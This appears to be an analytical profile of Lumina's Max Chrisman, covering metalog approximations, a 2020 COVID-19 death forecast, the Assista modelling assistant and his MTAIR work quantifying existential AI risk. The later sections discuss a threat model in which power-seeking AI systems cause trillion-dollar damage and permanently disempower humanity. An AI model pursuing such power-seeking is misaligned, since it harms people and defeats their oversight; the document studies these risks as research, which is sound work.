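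The paper's method replaces the exact formula with a very close approximation:

1. The researchers calculated nine percentiles of the sum in advance, for many combinations of the number of variables (N) and their spread (σ).
2. A user looks up the nine percentiles for a given N and σ, or interpolates between the nearest entries.
3. Multiplying the logarithms of these numbers, scaled by N, by a fixed matrix gives the nine coefficients of a metalog.

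The team checked the method at nearly 11,000 combinations, with up to 100 variables. The largest error in any cumulative probability was just under one percentage point, and the largest error on each curve averaged 0.4 points. Most of the error came from interpolation, so a finer table would reduce it. The method assumes that the variables are independent and have the same distribution, which might not be true of fires during a single drought.

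Chrisman's co-authors, Savage and Keelin, seem to have come up with the original idea. In *Tom Keelin's Metalog Distributions*, Savage writes that the two of them discovered the approach and that "mostly Tom" wrote it up. Chrisman may have worked on the calculations, since Lumina hosts the tables in its *SoLN paper supporting materials*. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper on the metalog's properties. In *Queuing theory application of MetaLog*, he says the paper derives a formula for partial expectation, the part of an average that comes from outcomes beyond a threshold. An insurer could use the formula to price losses above a deductible.

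### Decisions without precedent

Chrisman argues that machine learning depends on the past predicting the future. This premise fails for a new kind of project, an untried policy, or a world changed by technology or a pandemic. In such cases, he thinks people need explicit models that break the question into parts they can estimate. Lumina's *Decision analytics* makes a milder case for combining data with the judgment of experienced people.

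The argument is strong against a program that predicts sales from past sales, but weaker against a language model, which can reason about a new situation from general knowledge much as an expert does. Explicit models also depend on the past, because experts base their estimates on experience.

Chrisman accepts that every forecast is subjective. He answers the common objection that such a model only makes its author's guesses look rigorous by appealing to calibration, which means that events a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance should happen about 30 percent of the time. Two calibrated forecasters can still disagree, with one giving rain tomorrow a 30 percent chance and the other 80 percent, but the one whose probabilities are usually closer to 0 or 100 percent is more informative.

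This works for weather forecasters, who get a result every day. It helps much less with unprecedented decisions, which are rare and may take decades to resolve, and a good record on other questions might not carry over to them. Chrisman's experience also supports the objection. He recalls a large Lumina project in which experts gave ranges that were too narrow despite careful questioning, and some technical milestones they thought unlikely within ten years were reached in one. Still, a critic of an explicit model can see each guess, change it and check whether the conclusion changes, which is much harder to do with an intuitive judgment.

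### Rigs-to-Reefs

One of Lumina's best-known projects dealt with the future of California's offshore oil platforms. The leases required the platforms to be removed completely. The main alternative was to cut them off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as artificial reefs. According to INFORMS (2015), this would save up to $500 million and help preserve marine life. The groups involved eventually nearly agreed on the reef plan, and California's legislators almost unanimously passed a law allowing it.

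Henrion ran the analysis with Brock Bernstein and Surya Swamy, and INFORMS (2013) announced that it had won the 2014 Decision Analysis Practice Award. Chrisman was not an author, so his connection to the case is through the software.

The team used multi-attribute analysis, which scores each option on several criteria, such as cost and effects on marine life, and lets people weight the criteria differently. This can help opponents find out whether they disagree about facts or about priorities. The accounts of the case come from the modellers and the association that gave them a prize. Nobody knows what the groups would have decided without the model, and an option that saves so much money and also protects wildlife might have won anyway. The case shows that a diverse group can work with such a model and largely agree in the end, but not how often this happens.

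### A forecast of US COVID-19 deaths

On 10 March 2020, Chrisman publicly forecast how many people would die of COVID-19 in the United States that year. He decided in advance to count every death whose certificate listed COVID-19 as an underlying or contributing cause.

He began with the outside view, an estimate based on broadly similar past cases. Seasonal flu had killed between 12,000 and 61,000 Americans a year over the previous decade. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 34,000, and the one in 1918 about 550,000. From these figures he set his 25th percentile at 25,000 deaths, his 75th at 80,000 and his 99th at 550,000. A reader asked why he hadn't scaled up the 1918 deaths, since the population had more than tripled. He replied that medical progress would lower the toll and that he wanted only a rough starting point.

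Then he turned to the inside view, a detailed account of the case itself. Reported deaths worldwide had been rising in a straight line since 1 February, and at that rate would reach 33,640 by the end of the year. If 5 percent of these were in the US, the American total would be 1,682. Chrisman found the straight line hard to explain, since infections tend to multiply, but he lowered the bottom of his range because of it. In hindsight, the line probably combined a shrinking outbreak in China with growing ones elsewhere.

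He also built a model in which people moved day by day from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. If a contagious person infects 0.2 others a day for four days, each case leads to 0.8 new ones and the outbreak fades. If the person is contagious for six days, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak grows. Because his inputs fell on both sides of the threshold of one new case per infection, the model's median was 401 deaths and its mean was 881,000. He judged the model too sensitive to its inputs to predict the number of deaths, but used it to raise his estimate of the probability of a disaster. He then fitted a metalog distribution to his revised percentiles.

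| Deaths in 2020 | Chance of a higher total in Chrisman's forecast |
|---|---|
| 1,923 | 90% |
| 36,447 | 50% |
| 271,900 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 2,000,000 | 1% |

Provisional figures later put the total at 377,883, about ten times his median. They include contributing causes, so they fit his counting rule better than the final statistics, which use only the underlying cause, as NCHS's *2020 Final Death Statistics* (2022) explains. Interpolating between the rows of the table shows that his forecast gave a total that high about a 7 percent chance.

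A calibrated forecaster will see a result this extreme about once in 14 forecasts, so one case can't show that Chrisman was poorly calibrated. It also doesn't support his claim in the post that his forecast was as accurate as a specialist's, and perhaps more accurate. Anyone who planned around the median would have been badly unprepared, though he had warned readers not to reduce the forecast to a single number. According to Lumina's *exponential growth*, he published an updated forecast two weeks later.

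### An AI assistant for model building

In 2023 Chrisman used Analytica to model existential risk from AI. By October 2024 he was also giving talks about using AI to build models. He demonstrated the resulting assistant, Assista, in February 2025, when Analytica 6.5 was still in beta testing. *Demo of Assista, the new AI assistant in Analytica* was Lumina's announcement.

Users type requests in ordinary language. They can ask what a model does, or have the assistant write a formula or add a variable. Lumina's *Assista*, a documentation page, describes how it works:

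1. Analytica sends the request, the conversation so far and details of what the user is looking at to Lumina's server.
2. A language model works out which skills, information and actions the request needs.
3. The server searches the documentation and the user's model for relevant material, then passes it with tailored instructions to a language model, which in mid-2025 was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.
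4. If the server detects a mistake in the answer, it sends the answer back with a description of the problem and more reference material.

At that stage the assistant had no access to the numbers in a model's results, so it was little help in interpreting them. Lumina reported that the assistant was often, but not always, useful for turning a messy problem into an influence diagram. Anchoring is also a risk here, because a user who starts from a suggested diagram may never think of a variable that it leaves out.

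Chrisman lists three conference and society talks on the subject from 2025. In March he spoke to the Society of Decision Professionals in Vancouver on AI assistance in decision-making, and in August to its Australasian chapter on AI as a "collaborative partner". In his September keynote at the SiRAcon conference in Boston, he asked whether AI was the biggest risk to risk analysis or its future.

By June 2026, Lumina's product page advertised that Assista could help interpret data and build a model from a single request, such as one for a model to help a shoe shop's manager set prices. The page also advised users to verify critical outputs.

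## Joining the project on Modeling Transformative AI Risk

Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) was a project to map the disagreements about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and turn the map into a quantitative model. The project was already using Analytica in July 2021, when David Manheim (2021), one of its leaders, began a series of posts about MTAIR. The earliest MTAIR publication that Chrisman lists is from January 2023.

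### The map and its makers

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn a diagram of the main disputes about AI risk. The MTAIR team expanded it, adding modules on computer hardware, routes to highly capable machine intelligence, the speed of its development, safety research and possible catastrophes. An arrow between two nodes meant that information about one should change the probability of the other. For example, whether an advanced AI would pursue goals affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how fast its abilities might grow and so how likely a catastrophe is.

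The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year. Manheim led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander, who worked at the laboratory, and Sammy Martin was also on the team. In 2021, the plan to fill the map with experts' probabilities had largely not been carried out. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the summary report from June 2022, describes an initial software version that could accept these probabilities.

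Chrisman is not an author of that report. The acknowledgements in the 2021 posts don't mention him either, though several people preferred not to be named. The two MTAIR articles he co-wrote in 2023 don't explain how he joined. The software is the obvious link, since the team was building a large model in a program whose development he headed, but that is a guess.

### The Fermi paradox article

In January 2023, Lumina published "Is the Fermi Paradox due to the Flaw of Averages?" by Englander, Chrisman and Yaakov Trachtman, an educator and independent researcher. Lumina also posted a version on the forum LessWrong, with a note that the work was part of MTAIR and that the project was exploring a similar analysis of AI risk.

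The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has detected one. Analyses usually start with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations, N, by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins and the average lifetime of a civilisation. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the usual single estimates with probability distributions, some spanning many orders of magnitude. They found a 52 percent chance that N is below 1, in which case it is not surprising that we haven't detected anyone.

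Chrisman and his co-authors rebuilt this model in Analytica. In one version, taking the median of each factor gave 2,000 civilisations and no chance of being alone. Using the full distributions gave a mean of 27.8 million, but a median of only 1.8 and a 48 percent chance of being alone. The mean was so high because a few of the possible galaxies had very many civilisations. The team could not reproduce the published figures exactly, even after examining the original code.

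They also thought that the distribution for the origin of life was too extreme, because it put nearly all the probability on life starting almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Two milder assumptions reduced the chance of being alone to 17 and 23 percent, which weakened the main conclusion but did not overturn it. The extreme version was also very sensitive to new evidence. Finding microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would lower the chance of being alone from 48.5 to 6.6 percent. Chrisman had heard the planetary scientist Chris McKay discuss possible signs of life on Titan in a 2011 talk at Foothill College, where Chrisman had once studied.

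One reader objected that the 2018 paper sidesteps the dispute. People who expect many civilisations don't think the factors are that low, and a distribution that includes very low values gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is fair, and it also applies to AI risk, where a distribution can record a disagreement without settling it.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In August 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander presented the model of AI risk in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, with an interactive version online. They offered it as a way to move past the dispute between "doomers" and "accelerationists", and cited Rigs-to-Reefs, where 20 of 22 organisations ended up backing the same plan.

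They based the model on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about APS systems, his term for AIs that have advanced capabilities, can plan, and understand their own strategic situation. Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
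| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10 percent. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are related, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But an estimator who judges the fifth step as if the fourth were still in doubt will get a product that is too low.

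### A distribution over opinions

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own estimates. Their median result was 9.15 percent, but the results varied enormously, and a few reviewers left out some estimates because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

Martin and colleagues represented this variation as meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over a probability estimate. They used the logit-normal distribution, in which the logit of a probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), follows a bell curve. Logits can take any value, so a bell curve fits them better than it fits probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. For each of the six questions, the model centres a bell curve on the median answer, gives it the same variance as the reviewers' logits, and converts it back into probabilities.

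Suppose three reviewers answer 20, 50 and 80 percent. Their logits are −1.39, 0 and 1.39, with a standard deviation of 1.39. The fitted distribution has its median at 50 percent, with a tenth of its probability below about 14 percent and a tenth above about 86 percent.

Analytica then estimates the product of the six by Monte Carlo simulation. The results depend heavily on whose estimates go in:

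| Estimates used | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's, without meta-uncertainty | 5% |
| All reviewers', without meta-uncertainty | median 9.15% |
| All reviewers', with their spread | 10% chance that it exceeds 17%, 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
| A selection of reviewers whom the article doesn't name, with their spread | 50% chance that it is below 1%, 10% chance that it exceeds 15% |

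The article describes the 17 percent figure as the level that about 10 percent of experts would exceed. This is imprecise, because the simulation can combine one reviewer's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next, so the result represents a population of imaginary experts.

### Does more uncertainty mean less risk?

A health economist writing as Froolow had already applied the method of the Fermi paper to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 prize contest. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, six questions based on Carlsmith's steps. A program then picked one answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, and Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6 percent. He concluded that people who worry about AI systematically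 overestimate the risk.

He explained that low and high answers don't cancel out in a product. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and even a final answer of 100 percent can't raise that result.

The January article had pointed readers to this essay. By August, Martin, Chrisman and Englander had responded to it. They reproduced the effect by adding meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's numbers, which lowered the median from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but they argued that the median is the wrong number to look at.

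A case with two factors shows why. Suppose each is either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, independently of the other:

| Factors | Product | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| both 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% |
| one of each | 0.09 | 50% |
| both 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% |

The median product is 0.09. The mean is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.25, exactly what someone would get by using the average of 0.5 for both factors. Anyone who has to bet on the event should use 0.25, because over many such cases it would happen a quarter of the time. The general rule is

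E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, measures how far x and y tend to be high or low together. For independent factors the covariance is 0, so widening their distributions leaves the mean product alone as long as their own means stay the same.

Froolow's data confirm this. In reply to a reader, he multiplied the plain averages of the survey answers and got 9.74 percent, close to the 9.65 percent plain average of his 5,000 simulated results. His headline figure was only 1.6 percent because he summarised those results with a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low values much more influence. That figure also fits badly with the rest of his results, since about 5 percent of the simulations put the risk at 50 percent or more, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability.

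Froolow answered that forecasters often pool opinions using the geometric mean of odds, and that he was mainly concerned with the whole distribution. He compared this to buying a house that might have dangerous wiring. Suppose a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, giving them a 50 percent chance of fire each year, while the rest have a 1 percent chance. If the overall risk is 10 percent, there is about an 18 percent chance that the bad electrician wired this house. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do. Froolow is right that the distribution matters for choosing what to investigate, and Martin and colleagues also thought that meta-uncertainty indicates how far new information might move a belief. But until the buyer finds out who did the wiring, the chance of fire is still 10 percent.

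#### Reversing the question

The supposed reduction also depends on the model's wording. Carlsmith's version is conjunctive, so catastrophe requires every step to happen. Someone else might say that humanity survives only if it solves several problems. If the two factors in the table are the chances of solving two such problems, the median chance of survival is 0.09. The median risk is then 0.91, compared with 0.75 if both factors were fixed at 0.5, so more uncertainty now appears to make the world more dangerous. The mean risk is 0.75 in both cases.

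The right structure is still uncertain. The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks many things must go right, partly because any one of many developers could cause a disaster. The writer Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity might muddle through without a complete solution, as it has with earlier threats. Martin and colleagues thought people should be uncertain about this too, and suggested comparing models of both kinds.

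#### Why the Fermi case is different

Martin and colleagues replied that although both models multiply uncertain factors, uncertainty changes the answer about aliens and not the answer about AI because the two questions ask for different things. The Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely that number is to be below 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the galaxy has 10 billion other civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but giving only that estimate would hide the 50 percent chance that we are alone.

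Carlsmith's model estimates the probability of a single event. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3 or 33 percent, the risk before the toss is the mean, 18 percent. This explanation is sound, so someone can accept the 2018 paper and still reject Froolow's headline.

#### Two details that need correcting

The paper also states, incorrectly, that the median of a product falls as meta-uncertainty rises, whatever the shape of the distribution. For example, two independent factors could each be 0.55 with a 90 percent chance and 0.05 with a 10 percent chance. Each has a mean of 0.5, so the mean product is 0.25. But both factors are 0.55 in 81 percent of cases, so the median product is 0.3025, which is higher than the 0.25 it would be if both factors were fixed at 0.5. The claim about the median needs a condition on the distributions, but the argument about the mean doesn't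 depend on that claim.

The mean in their model also changes, falling slightly because the program keeps each input's median fixed while widening the distribution. They call the difference imperceptible in their graph, but it would matter at extreme levels of uncertainty. Each input would then be close to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the mean product would approach (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent. They note that keeping the means fixed instead removes the problem.

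### Inside and outside views

Carlsmith's step-by-step account is an inside view. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions had stayed sceptical of such accounts in a recent tournament, even after long discussion with AI experts and despite agreeing with them on many shorter-term predictions. The scepticism seemed to be about this kind of argument in general. Martin and colleagues therefore added an outside view, with five considerations:

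- Humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans.
- Past predictions of catastrophe have often failed, partly because forecasters underestimate how people will respond to a warning.
- It would be surprising if this happened to be the most important century in history, although economic growth is now so fast that it can't continue for more than a few thousand years.
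- Long-range forecasts that nobody can check along the way have a poor record.
- Predictions about transformative technologies, including AI, have often been too optimistic about what the technology would do.

These considerations are notes in the diagram and don't enter the calculation. The user thinks about them and enters credences from 0, for no risk, to 1, for certain catastrophe. The user also decides how much weight to give Carlsmith's model compared with the outside view. If the model gives 5 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent, a simple weighted average is 4 percent with a weight of 3 to 1 in favour of the model, and 3 percent with equal weights.

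This approach makes an otherwise hidden judgment visible but does little to improve it. Past apocalyptic predictions and the displacement of other species support opposite conclusions, and the model cannot determine which is the better comparison. The authors called the approach simplistic.

### Limits and objections

The model details only one way a catastrophe might happen. Froolow separately tested how much such modeling choices matter by letting catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) come in either order. This change alone cut his estimate by about a third.

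Treating the six inputs as independent is another serious simplification. A reviewer who thinks AI is hard to control will probably give high answers to several questions. Suppose half the reviewers give 0.9 to both of two questions and half give 0.1 to both. The products are 0.81 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.41, while independent draws would give a mean of 0.25. The authors acknowledged that the covariances were probably not zero, but did not estimate them. Leaving them out could make the model understate the mean risk.

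A workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, produced more objections, which appeared in the comments on the article:

- The threshold of $1 trillion in damage doesn't suit every scenario. An AI might gain power legally and gradually, with no obvious disaster on the way. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count.
- Even if safe systems are hard to build, some developers might succeed and use theirs for defence. Anyone estimating the later steps has to average over worlds with and without such help.
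- "Advanced capabilities" is too vague. The participants wanted separate estimates for skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and propaganda.
- Most forecasts of AI progress concern general human-level ability, which isn't the same as the planning and strategic abilities in Carlsmith's definition.
- The model leaves out structural risks, in which rapid change leads to disaster without any AI seeking power.

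The participants also wanted to give the outside view more weight than the default setting did, and suggested equal weights. They thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but didn't want to replace it with an equally biased pessimistic one.

Commenters also debated whether this was a model at all. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. One commenter argued that the MTAIR model qualified because it runs through a sequence of causal steps, and that nobody has an equation for the political steps. Another thought an economist would want a model whose results follow from the incentives and behaviour of AI laboratories, regulators and thieves. The MTAIR model doesn't meet that standard, since its main inputs are people's opinions about each step. Researchers can use it to find which opinion affects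 the answer most, but not which one is correct.

### Later work

Froolow had expected MTAIR to provide definitive numbers to replace those from his survey. The August 2023 model didn't, because it relied on the existing reviews of Carlsmith and let users enter their own estimates.

A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (AMTAIR), tried to automate the slow work of turning written arguments into formal models such as Bayesian networks. Its *Preface* credits Manheim, Sam Clarke, Englander and their collaborators with showing that this could be done by hand. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a diagram combining Carlsmith's steps with outside-view estimates, and attributes it to Manheim's 2021 posts. The diagram's labels match those in the model Chrisman co-wrote in 2023, so the attribution is probably a mistake.

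Other researchers continued to break AI risks into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces pathways from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith analyzed a single route.

Chrisman's own list of articles and talks, which runs to September 2025, has no later title on existential risk. In October 2023 he gave a plain-English introduction to AI at a retirement community in Saratoga, California, and in November he wrote a blog article on whether GPT-4 passes the Turing test. He gave an interview on a podcast about generative AI in September 2024.
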